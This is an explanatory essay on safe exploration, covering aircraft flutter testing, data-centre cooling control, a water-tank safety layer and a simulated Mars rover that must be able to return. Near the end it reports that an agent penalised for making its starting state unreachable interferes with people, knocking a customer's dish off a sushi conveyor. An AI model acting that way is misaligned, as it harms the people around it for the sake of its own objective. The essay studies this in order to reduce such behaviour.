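Suppose an aircraft's tail vibrates ten times a second. If the damping ratio $\zeta$ is 0.02, a 1-centimetre vibration shrinks to about 0.3 centimetres within a second. If $\zeta$ is −0.02, it grows to 3.5 centimetres in a second and would reach 43 centimetres in three, unless the tail broke first. Engineers therefore have to learn how damping varies with airspeed, and especially the airspeed at which it reaches zero.

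### Shaking an aircraft on purpose

According to Kehoe, crews originally just flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to show that it was stable. This was dangerous because, as Von Schlippe (1936) explains in *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, the vibration is absent below the flutter speed, so a smooth flight gives the crew no idea how close they are to it. Engineers also shook aircraft on the ground and calculated a flutter speed from the results, but the calculation used an empirical factor that ranged from 0.89 to 1.15 for wings, which alone could change the answer by almost 30%. The regulations limited aircraft to 75% of the calculated speed. Many designs could not meet this limit, and their makers had to prove them safe by flying them at 1.5 times their level speed.

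Von Schlippe describes a safer method, developed at the German manufacturer Junkers, and compares it to a way of testing thin bars. To find the load that would buckle a bar without actually breaking it, an engineer can press on it slightly off-centre, so that it bends a little from the start. The engineer plots the bending against the load and estimates where the curve would shoot up to infinity. The equivalent procedure for an aircraft goes like this:

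1. The crew flies at a fixed, moderate speed while an electric motor spins an off-centre weight inside the aircraft and shakes it.
2. They vary the speed of the motor to find the frequencies at which the aircraft vibrates most, and record the amplitude.
3. They fly faster and repeat the measurement.
4. They plot the largest amplitudes against airspeed. The curve falls at first, because the air adds damping, and then rises ever more steeply towards the flutter speed.

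This works because the amplitude depends on the damping. A simple vibrating system at resonance has amplitude $A = F / (2k\zeta)$, where $F$ is the force of the shaker, $k$ is the stiffness of the structure and $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, so halving the damping doubles the amplitude.

In a wind tunnel, the Junkers engineers tested the method on a model wing 60 centimetres long. From the curve, they predicted a flutter speed of 24 metres per second, which turned out to be correct. But when they moved the shaker from the front edge of the wing to the back, the test failed. The wing never settled into a steady vibration, and the flutter began in jerks. According to von Schlippe, a shaker at the back moves the wing in a pattern that works against flutter. The amplitude can therefore stay low even when the wing is close to fluttering.

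Von Schlippe thought more calculations and wind-tunnel tests should have come before any flight, but unnamed "circumstances" led Junkers to "disregard any eventual scruples" and go ahead with flights of a Ju 86. The flights went well. Without the balance weights that protected the rudders from flutter, the curve indicated a flutter speed that the engineers already knew from an accidental vibration on an earlier flight. With the weights on, the aircraft reached 400 kilometres per hour without a continuous rise in amplitude.

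### Why the useful readings are the dangerous ones

The table gives invented amplitudes, in millimetres, for three aircraft. Two lose damping gradually as they speed up, and the third loses nearly all its damping just before it flutters.

| Airspeed (km/h) | Flutters at 600, gradual | Flutters at 500, gradual | Flutters at 500, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
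| 400 | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| 450 | 15 | 29 | 10 |
| 480 | 17 | 66 | 12 |

(The amplitudes follow $10 / (1 - (v/v_f)^n)$, where $v$ is the airspeed and $v_f$ the flutter speed, with $n = 4$ for gradual flutter and $n = 40$ for abrupt flutter. They leave out the initial fall.)

If the instruments are accurate to about a millimetre, readings up to 300 km/h barely help to tell these aircraft apart. At 450 km/h, the amplitude clearly shows that one of the gradual aircraft is approaching flutter. But the abrupt one still appears safe at 480 km/h, where it vibrates less than the aircraft that can safely fly at almost 600 km/h. Its amplitude reaches 30 millimetres only at about 495 km/h, 5 km/h below its flutter speed.

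People, not a learning algorithm, chose these tests. The engineers at Junkers understood the physics and wanted one number rather than a model of everything the aircraft could do. But measuring it still gave them good reason to fly in the dangerous conditions an exploration policy would have chosen, because an aircraft's damping gets close to zero only near flutter.

### The loss of the Ju 90

In February 1938, Junkers lost the first prototype of the Ju 90, a four-engined, 40-passenger airliner, during a test flight. Kehoe attributes the crash to flutter. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Junkers Ju-90V1 D-AALU, Monday 7 February 1938*, the aircraft broke up at Dessau during tests at excessive speed. Of the three people aboard, the pilot, Karlheinz Kindermann, and an engineer, Erich Gast, bailed out, and a second engineer, Hahnemann, died.

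*New Junker ’Planes* (1938), a short report from Berlin in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, describes the test itself. The aircraft was flying at 310 miles per hour (about 500 km/h) while an electric motor shook it to imitate gusty weather. When the motor stopped, the vibration continued, and the crew had to jump. One would expect the vibration to continue if the aircraft was above its flutter speed, and to die away if it was below.

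The accounts differ on several details. The Manawatu Standard says four people were aboard and the victim's parachute failed to open. An earlier report, the Evening Post's *Crash During Test* (1938), places the crash at Nuremberg and says the pilot died. A second accident database, BAAA, names the same three people as Aviation Safety Network but dates the crash to 6 February. The two databases may well share a source, so their agreement on the names isn't strong confirmation.

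The exact cause is also uncertain. BAAA says part of the rudder broke off. Flutter could have torn it off, or its loss could have unbalanced the rudder and started the flutter. Kehoe gives the probable causes as inadequate equipment for shaking the aircraft and for measuring and recording its response. But none of these accounts gives the amplitudes at lower speeds, so it is unclear whether the crew missed a warning or there was none.

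Skipping the shaking would not necessarily have been safer for Junkers, because a test that disturbs an aircraft too little can miss dangerous flutter. In 1986, the crew of a Transavia PL12/T-400, a small aircraft, tested it for flutter using only turbulence and sudden movements of the controls. The aircraft passed, but on a later flight in rough weather its rudder and tail boom began to oscillate violently.

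### Predicting flutter before the flight

The most effective way to avoid flying near the flutter speed is to estimate it first by other means. Bartley's *Flight Flutter Testing of Multi-Jet Aircraft*, a 1958 symposium paper, describes how Boeing did this for the B-52 bomber. The computers of the time could not handle a full calculation, so the company built scale models and increased the wind-tunnel speed until the models fluttered. The flights served only to confirm the predictions. Crews flew each arrangement of fuel and tanks only at speeds that wind-tunnel tests or calculations had already cleared with a safety margin.

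This moves the destructive part of the experiment to a model. If the predicted flutter speed is well above the aircraft's design limit, the crew can stop at the limit. They won't learn exactly where flutter begins, but they don't need to know.

Predictions can be wrong, though. On the B-52, the least damped vibration in flight had shown no sign of trouble in the wind tunnel. Boeing's engineers measured the real aircraft and found that the model's engine supports had the wrong stiffness. Once they corrected it, the model matched the flight data well. They were able to discover the error safely in flight partly because this aircraft's flutter developed gradually, giving warning at speeds well below the critical one.

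Engineers still rely on predictions and ground tests. Schwochow (2025) describes a ground vibration test on a replica of the Horten IV, a flying wing. Pilots of the original had reported a tendency to flutter, and the test was meant to make surprises on the replica's first flight less likely. SpaceWar reports that in another set of tests, a team updated its computer models with data from ground vibration tests and predicted flutter at 56 metres per second before the aircraft flew.

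Even without better predictions of flutter, testers can also avoid risking a crew's lives by using unmanned aircraft, though a crash could still destroy the aircraft. The pilots' association AOPA notes that NASA, Lockheed Martin and a US Air Force laboratory used unmanned aircraft for flutter research in 2012.

### Warnings during the flight

Most of the other changes give the crew earlier warning, but the crew must still approach the flutter speed to determine it exactly.

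Engineers have found better ways to shake an aircraft in flight, including small rockets, moving weights, oscillating control surfaces and small motor-driven wings called vanes. On the B-58 bomber, they had to shake the structure at least three to four times as hard as natural turbulence did to get acceptable data. Weak shaking scatters the damping estimates and can fail to reveal flutter. In one test in the 1950s, the crew flew past the flutter speed without knowing it, because sudden rudder movements caused no trouble. Small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower.

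Instruments also improved. In the 1940s, crews recorded vibrations on photographic paper that someone had to develop before anyone could look at it. By the 1950s, radio links sent the measurements to engineers on the ground while the aircraft flew. This gave faster warning and also meant that the flutter engineer no longer had to be aboard. The engineers could stop the shaker, watch the vibration die away, and work out the damping by rearranging the earlier formula:

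$$\zeta = \frac{1}{2\pi n} \ln \frac{x_0}{x_n}$$

If a vibration falls to half its size in five cycles, $\zeta$ is about 0.022. If it takes ten cycles at the next speed, $\zeta$ has dropped to about 0.011, which gives the engineers reason to worry. From the 1970s, computers made these estimates much faster.

Crews expand the flight envelope in steps. They hold a speed, measure the damping, and go faster only if the trend looks safe. Boeing used steps of 5 to 20 knots on the B-52, and the shaker had an emergency stop that halted it in less than one cycle. Such a stop helps only below the flutter speed. Above that speed, the vibration keeps growing even after the shaker stops, as apparently happened on the Ju 90, and the pilot has to slow down before something breaks. A B-52 pilot has more time to do this than most, because the aircraft vibrates slowly. Its least damped vibration has a frequency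 of 160 cycles a minute. At that frequency, with damping of −0.02, the vibration would take almost four seconds to grow as much as the tail vibration in the earlier example grows in one.

Stepwise testing worked well on a KC-135 tanker with winglets, small upright surfaces at the wingtips. As the aircraft flew faster, two of its vibrations began to interact and their damping fell gradually, until the engineers ended the test because it was no longer safe to continue. On an F-16 fighter carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, they could check their prediction against the actual failure because, as with the drone's crashes, the failure did little harm. The vibration in this arrangement grows only to a limited size, so the pilot could safely fly to the point of zero damping. The engineers had closely predicted the speed at which this happened by extending a straight line through the earlier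 measurements.

That result doesn't hold for every aircraft. Stringham and Lenk (1958), in *Flight Flutter Testing Using Pulse Techniques*, describe one case where the trend in damping predicted flutter and another where they couldn't validly extrapolate from it. Kehoe warns that damping can drop sharply when airspeed rises by only a few knots, and doubts that the methods in use in 1995 could predict this in time.

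Smaller steps reduce this risk, but they take many flights. Clearing the basic F-14 fighter took 489 runs of the shaker. Small steps do not eliminate the risk, because the engineers measured damping only at each test speed. Kehoe considers the acceleration from one test speed to the next the most hazardous part of the procedure. As the aircraft accelerated, the engineers watched the vibrations on paper charts and judged from experience whether to tell the pilot to stop. Kehoe recommends that computers estimate the damping continuously, including during acceleration, and that researchers look for ways to determine the flutter speed from flights well below it.

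## Cooling a data centre and controlling water tanks with small test inputs

Engineers who run factories and cooling systems can often learn what they need from much gentler tests than those of flutter testers, who had to fly close to the failure they were measuring. In 2018, a team at Google reported that an agent had learned to control the cooling of a large data centre from three hours of small random changes to its fans and valves.

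### Why normal operation teaches an agent so little

Control engineers call the system they are controlling a *plant*, whether it is a refinery or a room full of servers. Suppose that a server room's temperature follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.6\,u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the number of degrees above the target and $u_t$ is the extra fan speed. The existing controller always sets $u_t = x_t$, so the excess halves at every step. An agent that learns from the logs of this room can't recover the two coefficients, because the model $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$, in which the fans do nothing, also fits the logs perfectly. An agent that believed this model would turn off the extra cooling to save power, and the excess would grow by 10% at every step.

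Excitation solves this problem. If the controller adds a small random amount $e_t$ to the fan speed, the room follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t - 0.6\,e_t$, and the response to $e_t$ reveals the effect of the fans. Inputs are *persistently exciting* if they keep varying in enough independent ways for the data to determine every coefficient of the model. If $\varphi_t$ is the list of quantities the model uses to make its prediction (here $x_t$ and $u_t$), a common version of the condition is that for some $\alpha > 0$, every window of $N$ steps satisfies

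$$\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+N} \varphi_t \varphi_t^\top \succeq \alpha I$$

This means no weighted combination of the quantities stays at zero throughout the window. The original logs fail the test because $u_t - x_t$ is always zero in them.

An input can meet this condition and still do damage. In *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, Liu and Khosravi (2026) warn that persistently exciting inputs can break safety limits or damage components when engineers don't yet understand the system well. Abbeel and Ng's fear that E3 might blow up a chemical plant is an extreme example. Even harmless tests disturb production and, as Shardt notes, can cause "angst amongst the operators".

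Engineers therefore look for *plant-friendly* tests. According to Lee, Rivera and Mittelmann (2003), the test signal should be as short as possible, keep valves and motors away from their limits, restrict the size of each change, and disturb the controlled quantities as little as possible. These aims conflict with persistent excitation, because a shorter or weaker signal gives less information. *Plant friendly input design for system identification* treats the conflict as an optimisation problem of finding the least disruptive signal that still produces a model of the required accuracy.

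### Three hours of random changes at Google

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, worked on a server floor with dozens of air-handling units, which cool hot air with cold water and blow it back towards the servers. Each unit has two controls, one for its fan speed and one for how far its water valve opens. The team wanted to keep air temperatures and pressures near their targets while using as little power and water as possible. Air that is too hot can slow the servers or damage equipment.

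The agent began with a model that predicted no change at all. It then varied each control by a random walk:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Every 30 seconds, each fan and valve setting changed by a random amount no larger than $\Delta$, and went no further than the edge of its safe range. The team based this range on records of past operation and limited the size of each change because large changes may wear out the hardware. Over three hours, each setting changed 360 times.

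From these data, the agent fitted a linear dynamics model:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C d_{t-1}$$

Here $x$ contains the temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan and valve settings, and $d$ the conditions that the agent can't control, such as the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The agent has to learn the coefficients $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$. The team used the floor plan to reduce the number of coefficients. In their model, each reading depends only on nearby equipment, and similar locations share coefficients.

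The agent then used *model-predictive control*. Every 30 seconds, it used fresh measurements to calculate the lowest-cost plan for the next several steps, then carried out only the first step. The limits on range and step size still applied.

To test whether the deliberate variation mattered, the team trained the same kind of model on three datasets and let each version control the floor's cooling for about a day.

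| Source of the training data | Length | Average running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk within safe limits | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Normal operation under the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Best action under the current model, with no deliberate variation | 3 hours | 140.4 |

(Costs combine fan power and water use in arbitrary units, and cover only times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets.)

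The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the random walk but produced a worse controller. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so the model may have learned that offset rather than the effect of the valves. The third agent always acted as if its current model were correct, an approach called *certainty equivalence*, and performed worst. Abbeel and Ng's helicopter also used only exploitation policies, but its first model came from a pilot's frequency sweeps.

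The existing controllers were simple feedback devices, one per unit, that engineers had tuned by hand. The agent's running costs were 94% of theirs when it had the same kind of temperature target, and 90.7% when it controlled the aisle temperatures directly, a potential saving of about 9%. But the existing controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

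### Why random noise is enough in a linear system

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that for one important class of systems, elaborate exploration policies have little to offer over random noise. In the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) problem, the state follows

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and the cost of each step is a quadratic function of the state and the input. The agent knows the cost function but not $A$ or $B$.

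The agent starts with a controller that keeps the system stable. It works in periods, each twice as long as the last. Once it has enough data, it begins each period by estimating $A$ and $B$ and computing the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. It then follows this controller but adds random noise to every command, with less noise in each new period.

A rough calculation shows how much noise is best. Over $T$ steps, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ costs about $T\sigma^2$ and leaves a squared error of about $1/(T\sigma^2)$ in the estimates. The extra cost per step is proportional to this squared error, because small changes to the best controller barely affect its cost. Over $T$ steps, the errors therefore cost about $1/\sigma^2$. Leaving out constants, the total is

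$$\text{regret} \approx T\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

which is smallest when $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$ and then equals $2\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 steps that is 200, or 0.02 per step. Over a million steps it is 0.002 per step.

Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. With $d_u$ inputs and $d_x$ state variables, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and exploring with random noise achieves this rate. As in the server room, an agent must sometimes deviate from the best controller, because otherwise it can't distinguish the real system from others that would look identical under that controller.

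In a general MDP, the time this simple strategy takes can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. An agent with a table of counts must visit a state to learn anything about it. But a linear system has the same $A$ and $B$ everywhere, so the agent can use its response to small inputs near the target to learn how it would respond to large ones far away, and has no reason to visit the dangerous states.

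The proof's assumptions remove much of the safety problem, though. The starting controller already keeps the system stable, so the agent can recover from a bad input. The noise has no maximum size, and the system has no temperature limit, so an overheated server only adds to the penalty that the controller tries to minimise. At Google, the limits that engineers placed on the random walk protected the system.

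### Less exploration in later cooling systems

Most later work on cooling has explored more selectively or avoided live exploration. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes another Google system, which chose new cooling settings every five minutes. It discarded any action it had low confidence in, and operators could return control to the old rules at any time. Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, even though the team kept the system within a narrow operating range.

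*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of a similar algorithm in two commercial facilities. At each step, the agent considered 100,000 possible actions and predicted their effects with an ensemble of neural networks. After adding a margin for disagreement between the networks, it rejected any action that might break a limit. It usually chose an action with low predicted energy use and low uncertainty. Occasionally, it explored by favouring uncertain actions among those that had passed the safety check. In three-month trials, the agent used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers and broke its limits about as often as they did. The logs were also a problem, because the existing controller's actions varied so little that the learned model's predictions often didn't depend on them at all.

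Other teams trained their agents in simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) used learned simulations because trial and error might overheat the servers and shut them down, and Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives similar reasons. For supercomputers, *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends following simulated training with a "shadow mode", in which the agent receives live measurements but its decisions aren't carried out. This is safe, but it provides no data on the effects those decisions would have had.

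In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that logs can be enough to train an agent. They trained one only on records from a commercial data centre, then tested it there for 2,000 hours. It saved 14–21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety limit. Their model included physical knowledge that Google's linear model lacked, such as a symmetry between forward and backward motion in time, which may have compensated for the narrow data. Google's agent interacted with a real system for three hours during training, so their claim that this is "nearly impossible" seems too strong, but Google's engineers already knew a safe range for every control.

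### A safety layer for water tanks

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) try to make exploration safe when a linear model is only partly right. They tested their method in simulation and left hardware tests for later. The simulated plant has three connected water tanks, each with an adjustable outlet valve, and every water level must stay between 45% and 87%. The plant isn't linear because the flow through an outlet depends on the square root of the level. A Gaussian process learns the difference between the linear model's predictions and what the tanks do, starting with 200 measurements near steady operation.

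The agent explores by choosing a new *set-point*, or target level for each tank, and moving towards it:

1. It identifies the levels from which some valve setting would push the system back towards normal operation, even if the Gaussian process were as wrong as its uncertainty band allows. These levels form a certified safe set.
2. It scores possible set-points by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted value, and chooses one with a high score.
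3. Every second, an ordinary linear controller proposes valve openings. The safety layer changes them as little as possible to satisfy the worst-case condition from step 1.
4. The agent adds the new measurements to its data. As the uncertainty shrinks, the safe set tends to grow, and more distant set-points become available.

The safety layer's condition is

$$\nabla V(x)^\top \big(Ax + Bu + \mu(x)\big) + \beta\,\sigma(x)\,\lVert \nabla V(x) \rVert + \lambda V(x) \le s$$

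where $V(x)$ measures the distance from normal operation. The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$, including the Gaussian process's correction $\mu(x)$. The second allows for an error of up to $\beta$ times the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the system must return. The slack $s$ should be zero. The agent pays a heavy penalty for raising it, but can do so when no valve setting satisfies the strict condition, and the safety guarantee then no longer applies.

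Without the safety layer, the level in the third tank fell to 44.8% after about 131 seconds, below the 45% limit. With it, there were no violations in five iterations over about 2,000 seconds. This is a modest test, because the unprotected controller's set-point was 45.2% and the level fell only 0.4 percentage points below it. Keeping set-points at least half a percentage point from the limit would probably have prevented the violation too.

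The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. For the second tank, the 95% bands from one common type of Gaussian process contained the true value only 54.3% of the time, compared with 93.6% and 99.9% for two other types. The exact calculation took over a minute per query, so a controller that acts every second needs an approximation. The suitable approximations were fast enough, but their bands contained only about 83% of the true values for that tank. In a simpler test system, the bands contained just 37% of the true values during the first three iterations and the agent still broke no limits, so the lack of violations is weak evidence that the guarantee was valid.

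Tonini and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee applies to each step separately, without explicitly tracking the total risk. Liu and Khosravi limit the total by reducing the permitted risk each time the agent updates its model. If the agent is allowed a 1% risk at first, then 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, the total never exceeds 2%. Their agent starts very cautiously and needs no informative initial data, but the method assumes a stable linear system, and they too tested it only numerically.

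### Where small test inputs fail

Small test inputs show how a system behaves near its current state, but it may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to a tank's outflow at 66% full, the middle of the permitted range. At 45%, the line overestimates the flow by about 2%, but at 5% it gives almost twice the real flow. Sometimes even the direction of an effect changes. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, running two chillers instead of one used more energy at a cooling load of 200 tons and less at 800 tons. An agent that ran only small tests at low load would have wrongly predicted that a second chiller would increase energy use on a hot afternoon.

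Rare conditions are a separate problem because an agent that controls fans and valves can't vary the weather or the servers' workload. During Google's tests, the incoming water stayed at around 20 to 21 °C, so the model had no data on what would happen if a chiller failed and the water became much warmer. Lazic and colleagues suggest that long-term operation may require further exploration when rare conditions occur, but they did not try this. Experimenting then would also be risky, because a cooling system already near its maximum capacity can do little to correct a mistake.

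Test inputs also require a margin below the plant's operating limits, and efficient operation tends to reduce that margin. Google's team wanted to run close to the upper temperature limit because unnecessary cooling wastes power and water. An agent can use smaller inputs, but the error in its estimates depends on $T\sigma^2$, so inputs one tenth the size need a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy. Google's three hours of data collection would become twelve and a half days, and the weather and workload could change a lot in that time. If ordinary disturbances already push the plant up to its limit, no test input is small enough to be safe. The operators then have to move the plant away from the limit during the test or accept a less accurate model.

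## A simulated Mars rover that must be able to return

A cooling system usually recovers from a bad test input, but a rover that drives into a steep crater may never get out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safe exploration on this difference. The paper extends Abbeel's earlier complaint about E3 to nearly all exploration algorithms. These algorithms' guarantees assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent, although researchers tend to present ergodicity as "a harmless technical assumption".

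People learning risky skills usually make sure they can return or recover. A novice pilot of a model helicopter barely lifts off before landing again, and stays low enough that the helicopter would land safely if switched off. Skiers avoid slopes that lead to a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel impose a similar condition on an exploring agent.

### The chance of getting home

The agent starts in a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is some return policy for which

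$$E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\, E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}] \,\Big] \ge \delta$$

$B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does, so the inner expectation is the probability of getting home from $S_T$, the agent's state at the recall time $T$. The middle expectation averages this probability over the states the exploration policy might have reached by then. The agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities $P$, so the outer expectation averages over its belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the dynamics it considers possible. The designer chooses the safety level $\delta$. Moldovan and Abbeel assume for convenience that the recall has the same small chance of coming at every step.

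A single return policy has to work across the agent's whole belief. Suppose a rover knows that one of two tunnels leads home and the other is a dead end it can't leave, but not which is which. The rover has only a 50% chance of taking the way home, even though one exists.

A list of forbidden places wouldn't be enough, because the risk also depends on how often the agent visits them. If a ledge collapses once in a hundred crossings, a rover with a safety level of 0.95 can cross it five times but not ten.

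### A rover at the edge of a crater

In this example with invented numbers, a rover on the rim of a crater earns one point for every new patch of ground it sees. Driving into the crater would reveal ten patches. Driving to a lookout on the rim would reveal two, including the slope the rover would have to climb to get out of the crater. The rover estimates a 60% chance that it can climb this slope. Points lose 10% of their value with each move of delay, and the safety level is 0.9.

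An agent that only wants novelty compares two plans:

- **Crater first.** It earns 10 points at once. If it can climb out on the second move, it reaches the lookout on the third, which adds $0.6 \times 0.81 \times 2 \approx 0.97$ points, for a total of 10.97.
- **Lookout first.** It earns 2 points, returns to the rim, and enters the crater on the third move, which adds $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ points, for a total of 10.1.

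It drives straight in, with a 40% chance of never leaving.

The constrained agent can't do this, because 0.6 is less than 0.9, so it goes to the lookout. Suppose its camera judges slopes correctly 95% of the time. If the slope looks climbable, the probability that it is climbable rises to $0.57/0.59 \approx 0.97$, and the rover drives in. If the slope looks too steep, the probability drops to 0.07, and the rover stays out. Its overall risk of getting stuck is now 2%, and it still explores the crater 59% of the time.

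An agent that planned with its average prediction would overestimate its chance of escape. The slope is either climbable or not, so if the first attempt fails, all the others will too. But the agent would treat each attempt as having an independent 60% chance of success, and calculate that three attempts give a 94% chance of escape.

### Why the best safe policy is hard to find

The crater has only one unknown. With many unknowns, finding the best δ-safe policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a journey home. The journey can be pictured as a row of walls, each with three doors. Hidden switches control the doors, and a switch that opens a door in one wall may shut a door in another. The rover has some chance of getting home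 only if at least one setting of the switches leaves an open door in every wall. With 30 switches there are about a billion settings, and deciding whether any of them works is the same as solving the puzzle, so even checking a single trip can be this hard.

The difficulty comes from unknowns that affect several places at once. Moldovan and Abbeel can't assume there are none, because a safe agent needs to learn about places before it visits them.

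Their solution is to plan with the average dynamics after all, but to subtract a penalty for every move whose result is uncertain:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\Big]$$

The correction is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, with it, the average model never overestimates the chance of getting home. The agent first finds the return policy with the best guaranteed chance from each state. It then finds the exploration policy with the largest bonus that still satisfies the constraint. Standard methods solve both problems efficiently.

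In the crater, if the slope is climbable with probability $p$, the penalty for each attempt is $-2p(1-p)$. The guaranteed chance of escape, $v$, satisfies

$$v = p + (1-p)\,v - 2p(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad v = 2p - 1$$

The method therefore doubles the estimated risk of getting stuck. At $p = 0.97$, the guaranteed chance of returning is 0.94, and the rover still enters. At $p = 0.94$, that chance is 0.88, and the rover stays out even though the trip is safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their own examples.

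### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

The first experiments used grids in which every square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares as it moved. Moldovan and Abbeel ran 1,000 trials on the smallest grids (10 by 10) and 20 on the largest (40 by 40). They compared their method with three unconstrained explorers, including R-max. The constrained agent uncovered more of the map, because the others tended to get stuck before they had seen much of it.

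The second experiment used an orbiting camera's height measurements of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter many places that it couldn't leave. It began with a smoothed version of the map and could measure nearby heights more accurately than distant ones. Each explorer had 15,000 steps.

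| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

(The middle column gives the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.)

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious one. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to its average prediction, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained rover. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the rover could never be certain of a way back.

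Caution helped exploration here because a rover stuck in a crater can explore little else. It would not have helped Gandhi's team, because their drone could fly again after each crash. Moldovan and Abbeel report only one result for each safety level, so the table doesn't show how often a rover with a safety level of 0.70 would get stuck.

### Is an agent safe if it can return?

NASA faced a similar decision with a real rover in June 2004. JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission, reported in the news release *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* (2004) that Opportunity had been studying Endurance Crater from the rim for more than a week, and that engineers on Earth had driven a test rover up an artificial 25-degree slope. Four days later, it reported that the slope at the entry point was under 20 degrees, and that Opportunity would roll in with all six wheels and then back out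 to check its traction.

This is much like what the constrained agent does, except that NASA did not set a minimum chance of return. It considered what the rover might study elsewhere and decided that the older rocks inside were worth the risk of never getting out. Opportunity had already finished its main mission, so NASA had less to lose than on the first day. A fixed δ would have led to the same decision on both days. The rover drove out again that December.

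Some tasks can't be undone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out that an agent that must always be able to restore its starting state can never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs.

An agent that can return may still do harm. If the home state records only the rover's position, the rover can crush another team's instrument and drive home without violating the constraint. If the home state also includes the instrument, the rover can never return to that state after the crash, but crushing a hundred instruments would count no more than crushing one. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this objection with vases. They also show that penalising an agent when its starting state becomes unreachable can make it interfere with other people. In their simulated sushi restaurant, the agent knocks a dish off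 the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

They instead compare each action with doing nothing, and penalise the agent according to how many states it has made harder to reach. Breaking a hundred vases then brings a larger penalty than breaking one. A large enough reward can justify breaking eggs, but it could also justify breaking the vases, and they don't claim to have solved the whole problem.

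### How much the guarantee depends on the prior

The probability of return is an average over the agent's beliefs. If the rover in the example had started out 97% sure that the slope was climbable, it would have driven in without looking, whatever the slope was like. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) consider some prior knowledge unavoidable, as Yang and colleagues do. They also note that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must already know how to infer the dynamics from observable features. In the Mars simulation, it knew exactly which slopes it could climb. Opportunity's engineers, by contrast, trusted their 25-degree result only on rock, since the wheels might slip on loose sand.

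Another weakness is that the guarantee covers only one plan at a time. The algorithm plans again after every step and treats the agent's current position as its new home, even if the rover has just slid into a crater. At a safety level of 0.98, a rover that took 35 independent risks at the limit would have less than an even chance of surviving them all. Roderick and colleagues instead limit the probability of taking any dangerous action during the whole run. Their agent starts with a set of safe actions and a measure of how similar actions are to one another, so it can learn about a dangerous action by practising a safe one, much as a tightrope walker practises on a low rope.

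*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) replaces the probabilities with a known limit on how much the results of similar actions in similar states can differ. If the limit is correct, the agent can always get back to a known safe state. But the method only works for systems without randomness, and the designer has to supply the limit. All these methods assume an MDP, and in more general environments an agent may never see the same state twice.

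### Later work on return

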